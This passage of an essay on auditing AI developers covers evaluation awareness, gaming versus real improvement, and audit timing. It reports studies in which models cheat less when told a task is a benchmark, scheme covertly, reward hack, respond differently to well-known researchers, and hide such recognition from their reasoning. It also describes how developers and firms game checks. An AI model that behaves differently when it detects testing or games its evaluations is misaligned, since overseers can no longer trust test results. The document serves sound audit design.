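ED = behaviour in test-like contexts − behaviour in deployment-like contexts

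In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in ordinary use. If other evidence indicates a differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

An average score does not show the differential, however many runs it includes. Suppose half the runs look like tests and half like ordinary use. One model behaves safely in all the test-like runs and in none of the others, while a second behaves safely half the time in both. Both score 50%, but the first has a differential of 100 points and the second has none. The definition Vishwarupe and colleagues use requires only that behaviour differs between the two contexts, whatever the reason. They do not claim that models are aware in any philosophical sense.

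The differential in a model corresponds to the gap between a company's practice during an audit and its practice at other times. A model's differential is easier to estimate than a company's gap, because a researcher can give the same model the same task in two different contexts. The researcher still has to construct a context that resembles ordinary use, and for some tests no such context exists.

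### How much models change

A small experiment in November 2026 found a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark cut the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

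Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, compared how six models working on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a substantial one. Naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. A model might, for instance, treat a test as a measure of persistence and push past a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

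These two results don't necessarily conflict, since the models and tasks were different. But an auditor can't assume that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and so can't correct its score just by lowering it.

The identity of the person asking can matter too. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 different user identities. The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests.

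The average effects were small. When talking with well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. It marked answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. It didn't refuse their borderline requests any less often. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points.

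Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell for 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. But the researchers chose her because she had such a large effect on Claude, and they kept only tasks that showed some effect in a pilot. Their main measures were mostly models' self-reports rather than their behaviour in critical work.

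The finding is awkward for auditors because many of the people who test AI models are well known in the field. A prominent safety researcher who logs in under their own name may get slightly more cautious answers than a customer would. Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal this. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned recognising the user, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones. The study found an exception in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mentioned the user's identity in 63% of its reasoning traces.

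### Whose decision was it?

A model can behave differently in a test even if nobody at the developer intended it. Zhong and colleagues think the response to particular researchers is almost certainly an accident of training, and it is hard to see why a company would arrange it. In written guidance that cheema quotes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

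Training meant to make a model safer can widen the gap between its observed and unobserved behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. The models took fewer covert actions in tests, but they also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about it, covert actions increased. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

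It would be different if staff had trained a model on copies of the auditor's tests so that it would pass, or had measured a large difference between two scores and handed over only the more favourable one. The model's answers might look the same in all of these cases, so an auditor would have to examine the training data and internal messages and talk to the people who trained the model to find out whether staff had chosen to do either.

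## How does gaming differ from improvement?

Developers can try to raise an audit result by gaming, such as training a model on copies of the auditor's tests, or by real improvement, such as giving reviewers more time to read test results. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) analyses how people choose between the two when they face a series of increasingly difficult tests. Most developers will probably do some of each, and a small model of this choice shows what determines the mix.

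### Two kinds of effort

Suppose a developer can put extra effort into its release reviews (call this r) or into how the reviews look to an auditor (a). "Extra" means beyond what it would do without an audit. Reading test results for longer counts as r, and filling in last year's missing forms counts as a. The audit score then rises by:

score gain = αr + βa

The developer gets α points for each unit of real effort and β points for each unit of appearance work. Each point is worth w to the developer, perhaps through cheaper insurance or new customers. Real effort r and appearance work a together cost r²/2 + a²/(2γ), so each further unit of either costs more than the one before. A larger γ makes appearance work cheaper.

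The developer picks the r and a that maximise its reward minus its cost:

w(αr + βa) − r²/2 − a²/(2γ)

One more unit of real effort earns wα and costs r, so the developer keeps going until r = wα. One more unit of appearance work earns wβ and costs a/γ, so it stops at a = wγβ. Putting these back into the score gives a total gain of w(α² + γβ²), of which real effort accounts for:

real share = α² / (α² + γβ²)

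If α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 3, the auditor can't tell the two kinds of effort apart, and appearance work is three times as easy. The real share is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Anyone who took the score at face value would think the reviews had improved four times as much as they had. If the auditor starts comparing the forms with messages that reviewers sent at the time, and this halves β to 0.5, the real share rises to 1/(1 + 0.75), or 57%.

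The reviewers are working no harder than before, though, because r = wα doesn't contain β. Better evidence has made the score more accurate without making the company any safer. Raising the reward increases both kinds of effort by the same proportion, so the real share stays the same while the number of unearned points grows.

### When the same people do both

So far the model treats the two kinds of work as if separate teams did them. In practice, the reviewer who should be reading test results is often the person filling in the forms. A simple way to represent this is to add a cost of k × r × a, so that more of either kind of work makes the other more expensive. As long as the developer does some of both, real effort becomes:

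r = w(α − kγβ) / (1 − k²γ)

With k = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, the results are:

| Who does the work | β | Real effort | Appearance work | Real share of score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 1 | 1.00w | 3.00w | 25% |
| Separate teams | 0.5 | 1.00w | 1.50w | 57% |
| The same people | 1 | 0.45w | 2.73w | 14% |
| The same people | 0.5 | 0.80w | 1.02w | 61% |

When the same people do both jobs, halving β raises real effort by three-quarters, because reviewers get some of their time back. The case for hard-to-fake evidence is therefore much stronger when a company's safety staff are already stretched.

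The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general theory of rewarding people who have several tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' scores in tests of basic skills. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the formula Holmstrom and Milgrom derive comes down to:

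best reward = value of the measured task − value of the unmeasured task × effort displaced

"Effort displaced" is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of work on basic skills is worth 10, a unit on creative thinking is worth 15, and each extra unit on basic skills displaces 0.4 units on creative thinking. The best reward for a unit of work on basic skills is then 10 − 15 × 0.4 = 4, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If the two tasks help each other, the displaced effort is negative and the reward should be higher than 10.

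They also describe a case where the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how careful the contractor is, and a careless job is worthless. The contractor divides attention between speed and care, and will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for speed draws all the contractor's attention away from care, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee.

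Those are strong assumptions, but the willingness to work without a bonus seems reasonable for people who chose a career in AI safety. It also allows for a worse outcome than my table does, where an audit at worst adds very little real effort. If reviewers would have read the results carefully anyway, an audit that ties a lot of money to the forms could make their reviews worse than they would have been without an audit.

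Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides lowering the reward for the measured task. An employer can restrict the competing work or split the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI developer might have a compliance team write up the reviews so that the reviewers have time to read. That would also make decoupling easier, so the auditor would still need to talk to the reviewers.

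### Scoring rules that reward real work

An auditor who sees only signs of effort can sometimes still design a score that makes real work the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when this is possible. In their example, a student has a fixed amount of time to study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to the test score and 2 to the homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone.

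Studying is not the quickest way to do well on either piece of work, but the teacher can choose weights that make it the best use of time. This is possible because matching one hour of study on both pieces would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If marks rise at a steady rate, equal weights work, as does any split that gives neither piece more than two-thirds of the grade. If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 48 minutes, and no weights would make studying the best use of time.

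Their main theorem extends this to any scoring rule in which doing better on every item never lowers the result. If some such rule can induce the effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum can too. An auditor who finds that no set of weights works should therefore look for different evidence, because a more complex formula of this kind won't help.

For release reviews, the auditor might score both the signed forms and interviews in which reviewers explain the test results. Reviewers who read the results would do better on both. Filling in forms after the fact or rehearsing interview answers would each improve only one score. The developer may then find it easier to hold the reviews than to fake both kinds of evidence.

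The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each item and that the person being scored responds optimally. Neither assumption is safe in a first audit. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass/fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule. The pass/fail case matters for audits because a developer that only needs to pass has little reason to keep improving once it expects to pass.

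### Goodhart's law

People often sum up the problem with the slogan "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a popular version of a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The slogan covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, and the examples from release reviews here are mine:

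| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score reflects luck as well as quality | The developer with the best audit score was probably lucky and will look worse next time |
| Extremal | A pattern that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Longer reviews are usually more careful, but one that took six months probably sat in somebody's inbox |
| Causal | A regulator acts on the sign without affecting the quality | Developers with safety committees hold better reviews, so a regulator makes everyone form a committee, and the reviews stay as they were |
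| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the measure | A product team fills in forms for reviews that nobody held |

Only the adversarial variant needs another party with its own goals, and that party need not be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this variant the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The breeders wanted the money and had nothing against the authorities' aim of fewer snakes.

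The regressional variant of Goodhart's law occurs whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure. Suppose developers' true safety and the errors in their scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If a developer scores 20 points above average, the best estimate is that its true safety is only 10 points above average. So a score that overstates a developer's safety is not in itself evidence of gaming.

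The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on the gaps between the measure and the goal, and that pushing the measure up can make things worse if very large gaps are not rare enough. This suggests auditors should worry less about many small inaccuracies in a score than about the occasional way to earn a very high score by doing something dangerous.

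A capable developer can also interfere with the measuring. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which can shift effort towards what their evaluator checks or produce work that is harder to check. More checking helps against the first tactic. It may be self-defeating against the second if the difficulty of checking grows faster than the evaluator's ability, though this is a conjecture. A developer could similarly make its work harder to check by answering a request for review records with 40,000 pages of unsorted logs.

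### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a clear case of gaming. In 2006 the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They found that they could not meet the limits and also attract enough buyers, according to court documents summarised in the U.S. Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Instead they wrote software that recognised the published driving pattern of the official laboratory test. The car met the limits during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emissions controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

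Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Around 2012 some of them developed hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in the cleaner test mode. By 2014 the engineers had refined the software to use the steering wheel's angle to recognise tests better, and to switch to test mode only when needed. Company staff told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

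In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen spent the next eighteen months offering regulators innocent explanations. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges.

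The laboratory readings were correct because the cars did run clean during the test. The whole gap was between how they ran during the test and how they ran the rest of the time. On those figures alone, the case looks like an observation effect. It was gaming because engineers deliberately built in the difference to get a pass that was supposed to reflect driving on the road. In the effort model, γ was enormous, since copying the software to another car took almost no effort.

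A check under ordinary conditions catches both kinds of gap, whatever the cause. The settlement required Volkswagen to test its vehicles in use, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. To establish intent, investigators needed evidence of what engineers and managers had known.

### Twenty-seven private models

Intent is much harder to judge in the dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to give each model a score, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard's operator let companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the one they chose. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025.

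Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if every test is fair, because the highest score tends to come from the luckiest variant. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

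In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect, pointing out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can discard its worse scores gains from ordinary noise. LMArena's criticism of the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was stronger, since their results depended on a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen. Singh and colleagues also reported the results inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

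A rough calculation suggests that the number of votes explains part of the disagreement. The identical copies had scores with margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes per model would shrink both the margins and the advantage of picking the best score.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

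LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If the 27 variants really differ and Meta releases the one people like most, users get a better model by the leaderboard's own standard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers routinely have to choose among several candidates. The same procedure can therefore produce both real gains and lucky ones, and readers can't tell them apart from the published score.

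Testing a model other than the one people get is a different matter. Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He was referring to the team's use of different models for different benchmarks.

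Training on the leaderboard's own data falls somewhere between gaming and improvement. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, and reveals little about how real people vote. Even so, what the model learned mostly helped with one kind of test.

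The operator, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested in private keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A company that gets a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

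Arena did not accept its critics' main recommendation, that it publish every score, including those of private variants. Companies can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Fresh votes should remove most of the luck from a published score, but they can't correct for a model trained to please voters.

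### Writing down a review that already happens

Suppose a developer makes ten releases a year and gives eight of them a real review, but has signed forms for only five of those reviews. Before the audit, someone writes up the other three from notes and messages, and dates the forms honestly. The score rises from five to eight, although no review has improved. In the effort model, all of this is appearance work, and the real share of the gain is zero.

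Yet it would be odd to call it gaming, because it corrected a score that was too low. If the same person then writes two more forms, for the releases that nobody reviewed, the score rises to ten, which is too high. The clerical work is the same for all five forms. Because the effort model measures only changes, distinguishing the two cases also requires checking whether the score ends up closer to the actual practice or further from it.

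A form written in November but dated March misleads the auditor even if the review took place, because it hides that the developer kept no record at the time. Once staff write up reviews as they happen, writing the records may start to change how they conduct the reviews, for better or worse.

### Preparing for an audit

Educators have argued for decades about what counts as honest preparation for a test. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three, and nobody defends cheating, but reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to judge.

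Before an audit, an AI developer could move two engineers from testing internal AI systems to preparing release reviews. The reviews may really improve, but the internal systems get less attention. Whether the company is safer depends on which work mattered more, and the auditor may not have looked at the internal systems at all. The developer could also change its review procedure to match the auditor's criteria, which is an improvement if the criteria are good and a waste of time or worse if they are not.

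Coaching employees for audit interviews can also be either improvement or gaming. A manager trains reviewers by explaining a release policy they have never read, but not by giving them sentences to repeat. Managers who do either will probably describe the session as "audit preparation", and may believe it.

A developer can respond to a rehearsal audit by fixing the problems it finds or by hiding them. Suppose the rehearsal shows that reviewers get the test results only an hour before they have to sign. Managers can start sending the results a week earlier, or they can tell reviewers not to mention the short notice. To find out which they did, an auditor could check evidence that the rehearsal did not cover, such as file logs. If reviewers now have a week, the logs will show that they opened the files earlier, and their questions to the product team may show it too. If managers only coached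 the answers, the interviews will go well but the logs will look the same as before.

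## Should a developer know when and what will be checked?

A developer can rehearse for an audit only if it knows roughly when the auditor will come and what they will ask for. Auditors could withhold both. Surprise makes some kinds of cheating much riskier, but it also makes honest preparation harder and is difficult to arrange at an AI developer.

### When cheating pays

The simplest theory of deterrence treats cheating as a bet. Suppose a developer gains g by skipping a release review, an auditor discovers the omission with probability p, and discovery costs the developer F. Skipping the review pays if:

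g > p × F

Suppose a developer makes ten releases a year. It gains $2 million each time it skips a review, but loses $10 million in fines and customers for each skipped review the auditor finds. The auditor can check three releases a year and always detects a skipped review in a release it checks. If the auditor picks the three at random and tells nobody, every release has a 30% chance of being checked. The expected penalty for skipping a review is then $3 million, which is more than the gain, so the developer reviews all ten releases. If the auditor names the three in advance, the chance of a check rises to 100% for those and falls to zero for the other seven. The developer then reviews only the three named releases, even though the auditor does the same amount of work.

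A published audit date has the same effect on time. If the auditor can see only what happens on the day of the audit, p is zero on every other day of the year. The effect therefore depends largely on whether evidence lasts. An auditor who arrives in November can learn from old logs that nobody opened the test results in March, but can't measure how polluted the air was in March.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

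Air pollution monitoring is a good place to look for this kind of cheating because American regulators have published their monitoring dates for decades. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studies sites that measure airborne particles under the Clean Air Act. Most collect particles on filters that a laboratory has to analyse, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites save money by measuring only one day in six. At the end of each year, it publishes the next year's dates. Counties with high readings face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal money for roads, so local officials have good reason to want low readings on those days.

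Zou used daily satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 monitoring sites on days when the monitors ran and days when they didn't. The air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dipped sharply on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

Few things in nature or business run on a six-day cycle, so it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the one-day-in-six calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. People had apparently been cutting pollution on those days rather than moving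 it to other days.

The gap varied with a county's particle level in the previous month. It was more than 7% when that level had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when it had been far below. This fits the deterrence condition, since a bad reading has worse consequences for a county that is close to a violation.

Zou has less evidence about who was responsible. Some cities issued public warnings on days with bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day, but that is only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232, probably too few to explain the whole gap.

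More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found some response at sites far from a daily monitor. In 1993, running a site cost about $21,000 a year for one day in six and $41,000 for every day. Random dates might have been a cheaper remedy, but the agency chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates are harder to administer.

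Officials can exploit a known monitoring location much as they can a known date, and even daily monitoring would leave some places without a monitor. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, a study of China's change to automated monitors, found that local governments concentrated their efforts near the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2% relative to elsewhere.

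### Hiding an exaggeration in a small sample

Companies often produce more reports on themselves than an auditor can check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports the same figure twelve times. This would take six years at the half-yearly pace the European Union sets for large online platforms. In the simulation, an auditor compares some of the reports with the true figure.

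For an AI developer, the figure might be the share of alarms about its internal AI agents that staff investigate within a day. Suppose the true share is 45% and the company reports 50%, a false gain of 0.05. The auditor can't object to every discrepancy, because an honest company that based its report on a sample of alarms would also be slightly wrong by chance. So the auditor flags a report only if:

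|reported share − true share| > 1.96 × √(reported share × (1 − reported share) / n)

Here n is the number of cases behind the report, and the factor 1.96 means that an honest report sets off a false alarm about 5% of the time. For a sample of 1,000 the threshold is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031

For a sample of 100 it is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098

When the company has reported on 1,000 alarms, the threshold is 0.031, so the auditor flags the false gain of 0.05. With 100 alarms, the threshold is 0.098, so the same exaggeration passes. The threshold equals 0.05 at about 384 alarms, so a company that can choose a smaller sample can exaggerate by five points without being flagged. If a regulator added a fixed tolerance of 0.05 to the threshold, the company could exaggerate by that much with a sample of any size.

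Burnat and Davidson tried several ways of cheating against several ways of auditing. The main results were:

| How the auditor works | Company exaggerates every report | Company exaggerates only when it expects no check | Company exaggerates and reports on 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every third report, on published dates | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Checks four reports at random, on secret dates | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
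| Checks every third report, on published dates, and rejects samples under 500 | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Starts with two published checks, and checks every report after a suspicious gap | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |

A company that knows the audit dates can tell the truth in the four reports the auditor will check and exaggerate in the other eight. When the dates were secret, the company had to guess which reports were safe, and the auditor caught it in all 30 runs. This is unsurprising, because the chance of guessing all four dates correctly is 1 in 495. A company that exaggerated in only one of the twelve reports would escape detection two times in three.

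Keeping the dates of checks secret doesn't prevent the trick of reporting on a small sample, since that trick doesn't depend on the schedule. Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposed it at the first check, but the same rule would penalise an honest company that had only 200 alarms to report on.

Escalation helped against a company that exaggerated every report. The auditor found the gap at the first check and checked every report after that, so only four exaggerated reports went unchecked, compared with ten under two checks without escalation. A company that was honest on the two published dates never aroused suspicion. With the small sample, the auditor noticed a gap of 0.05 and checked every later report, but still passed them because each gap was within the threshold for 100 cases.

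Checking more often also means accusing more honest companies. Over four checks, the auditor flagged an honest company at least once in 17–20% of runs. A stricter standard of proof brought this down to 6.5% or less, but the auditor then took longer to catch a company that made five estimates of its figure for each check and reported the best one.

These results come from synthetic data, and Burnat and Davidson chose the sizes of the exaggeration and the samples so that the tricks would work. The auditor also knows the true figure exactly, which real auditors seldom do. Most importantly, the simulated company never weighs a gain against a penalty, so the simulation can't predict which trick a real company would choose or whether it would cheat at all. Whether one lie in twelve is worth a one-in-three chance of discovery depends on g and F, which are not in the model.

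### Telling people what is on the test

Secrecy can also lead a developer to skip more reviews. Suppose the developer with ten releases has an auditor who recognises only half of the skipped reviews among the releases it checks. If the auditor keeps its choice of three releases secret, p is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and the expected penalty for skipping a review is $1.5 million. That is less than the $2 million gain, so the developer skips every review. If the auditor names the three releases in advance, the expected penalty for skipping one of their reviews is $5 million, so the developer reviews those three.

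| Skipped reviews that the auditor recognises | Real reviews if the three checks are secret | Real reviews if the auditor announces them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 3 |
| Half | 0 | 3 |

Secret checks spread the threat of a penalty over everything the developer does, so they work only if the threat to each release is still large enough to make the developer review it. In the bottom row, the developer would review all ten releases only if the auditor secretly checked five of them or the penalty exceeded $13.3 million. An auditor who can do neither should announce the checks and choose the three most dangerous releases.

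The economist Edward Lazear (2006) makes this argument about schools in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, which compares exams to police patrols. If there are too few patrols to deter speeding everywhere, the police can announce where they will be and at least slow the traffic there. Similarly, a teacher whose pupils find learning hard should tell them exactly what the test requires, because they might otherwise decide that studying isn't worth the effort.

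A small AI developer with no safety staff may be in the same position as those pupils. It may do very little if told only to manage catastrophic risk, but a published list of five things to do before a release might get it to do all five. This assumes the list contains the right things. A large developer with a safety department can reasonably face broader and less predictable checks.

### Random visits and fixed ones

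Lazear's argument is mainly about which behaviour to check. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, consider when to repeat inspections. In their model, a firm with a better reputation earns more. Its product's quality can rise or fall at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. A regulator pays for each inspection, learns the product's current quality and publishes it.

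If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should be random, with the same chance of a visit every day no matter how recent the last one was. The firm then has no safe period to relax in and no known date to prepare for. If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections should come at fixed intervals, because an inspector who returns the day after a visit learns almost nothing, and there is more to find out as time passes. Fixed intervals also make sense when firms care about quality for its own sake and need little pressure.

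A regulator who wants both should mix the two methods. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool, then picks firms from the pool at random. Firms keep working during the holiday because quality changes slowly in this model, so inspectors may still see the effects of neglect at the next inspection.

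Purely random visits would not reliably satisfy a law such as the one in Illinois, which requires an audit every year. If an auditor had the same chance of coming each week and came once a year on average, a developer would have a 36% chance of going a whole year without an audit. An auditor could instead wait six months after each audit and then choose a secret date in the following six. A developer that reached the eleventh month could predict roughly when the audit would happen, so this isn't quite what Varas and colleagues recommend.

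### Clean overalls and old buildings

A period without inspections would work badly for any problem that staff can fix in an afternoon. Finnish food inspections suggest how much advance notice matters. In *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022) examined records from meat, fish and dairy plants between 2016 and 2019. Inspectors gave a grade indicating a fault that impaired food safety or misled consumers in 16.2% of unannounced inspections, compared with 6.5% of announced ones.

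Announced and unannounced inspections differed most on faults that are quick to fix. Serious faults in storage hygiene were about nine times as common in unannounced inspections, and faults in working clothes nearly eight times. The ratio was only about three for building maintenance and about two for the plants' own sampling and testing. The gap was largest for the rule that a plant must display its last inspection report, which managers evidently followed when they knew an inspector was coming.

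Kosola and colleagues did not randomly choose which plants got a warning, and inspectors may have favoured unannounced visits for plants they distrusted. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a randomised trial in Danish public hospitals, avoided that problem and found no statistically significant difference between announced and unannounced visits. The researchers gave 23 hospitals a date for a management meeting and let them assume that surveyors would come two days before it. At 12 of the hospitals, chosen at random, the surveyors came about three months earlier than expected. Those hospitals fully met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often than the others (95% confidence interval from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often).

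The Danish trial was well designed, but the hospitals had little reason to prepare. Everyone had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect a hospital's accreditation, so F was close to zero and advance notice was worth very little. In Finland, by contrast, a bad grade meant a follow-up inspection. The Danish result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer could lose its insurance because of an audit.

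An auditor of an AI developer could sort the items to check in the same way. Advance notice makes a big difference to what the auditor finds when a team can fix the problem overnight, for example by filling in a missing form or switching on a neglected monitoring tool. An auditor loses little by announcing a check for competent reviewers, because the team can't hire and train a group of them in two weeks.

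### Surprise by appointment

An auditor can't walk into an AI developer unannounced, as a food inspector can at a fish plant. An outsider who is going to see a company's most valuable secrets needs vetting, a confidentiality agreement, a secure device and probably a member of staff to explain the systems. By the time all that is ready, many people know about the visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) does list unannounced assessments among the options, alongside periodic ones, ones that follow particular events, and ones timed by the developer. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in their highest level of assurance, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

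An auditor can, however, agree on access with the developer well in advance without revealing how they will use it. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights beforehand and making the assessments continuous. An evaluator who already works on site and has permission to open the records doesn't need to make a surprise visit. The developer has no date to prepare for, and the evaluator can ask to sit in on a review meeting the same day it takes place.

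Visiting auditors can get some of the same benefit if they announce the date but keep the sample secret. On the first morning, they might draw three of the past year's ten releases by lot, then ask for the messages and file logs from the reviews of those releases. A developer that had skipped some reviews would have to fake evidence for every one it skipped, and logs are much harder to forge than forms. In the effort model, the secret sample makes appearance work harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of logs for audits at the highest levels of assurance, to find out whether a company has withheld or altered anything. The method seems useful at lower levels too, since drawing lots takes almost no effort.

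An auditor can sample past activity only if the developer has kept records of it. If a company deletes internal messages after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in November can't read anything from before August. The auditor and the company would need to agree at the outset which records the company must keep and for how long.

Tying audits to releases also gives the developer some control over when it is audited. It can postpone a release, or use a new model internally for months before releasing it, without being audited in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents and major changes. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after such events, but only as a stopgap.

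Auditors testing a model need to keep their questions secret, but not the date of the test. If they send the questions through the developer's servers, staff there may be able to read them and train the next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that protects both the auditor's and the developer's secrets, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

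### What secrecy costs

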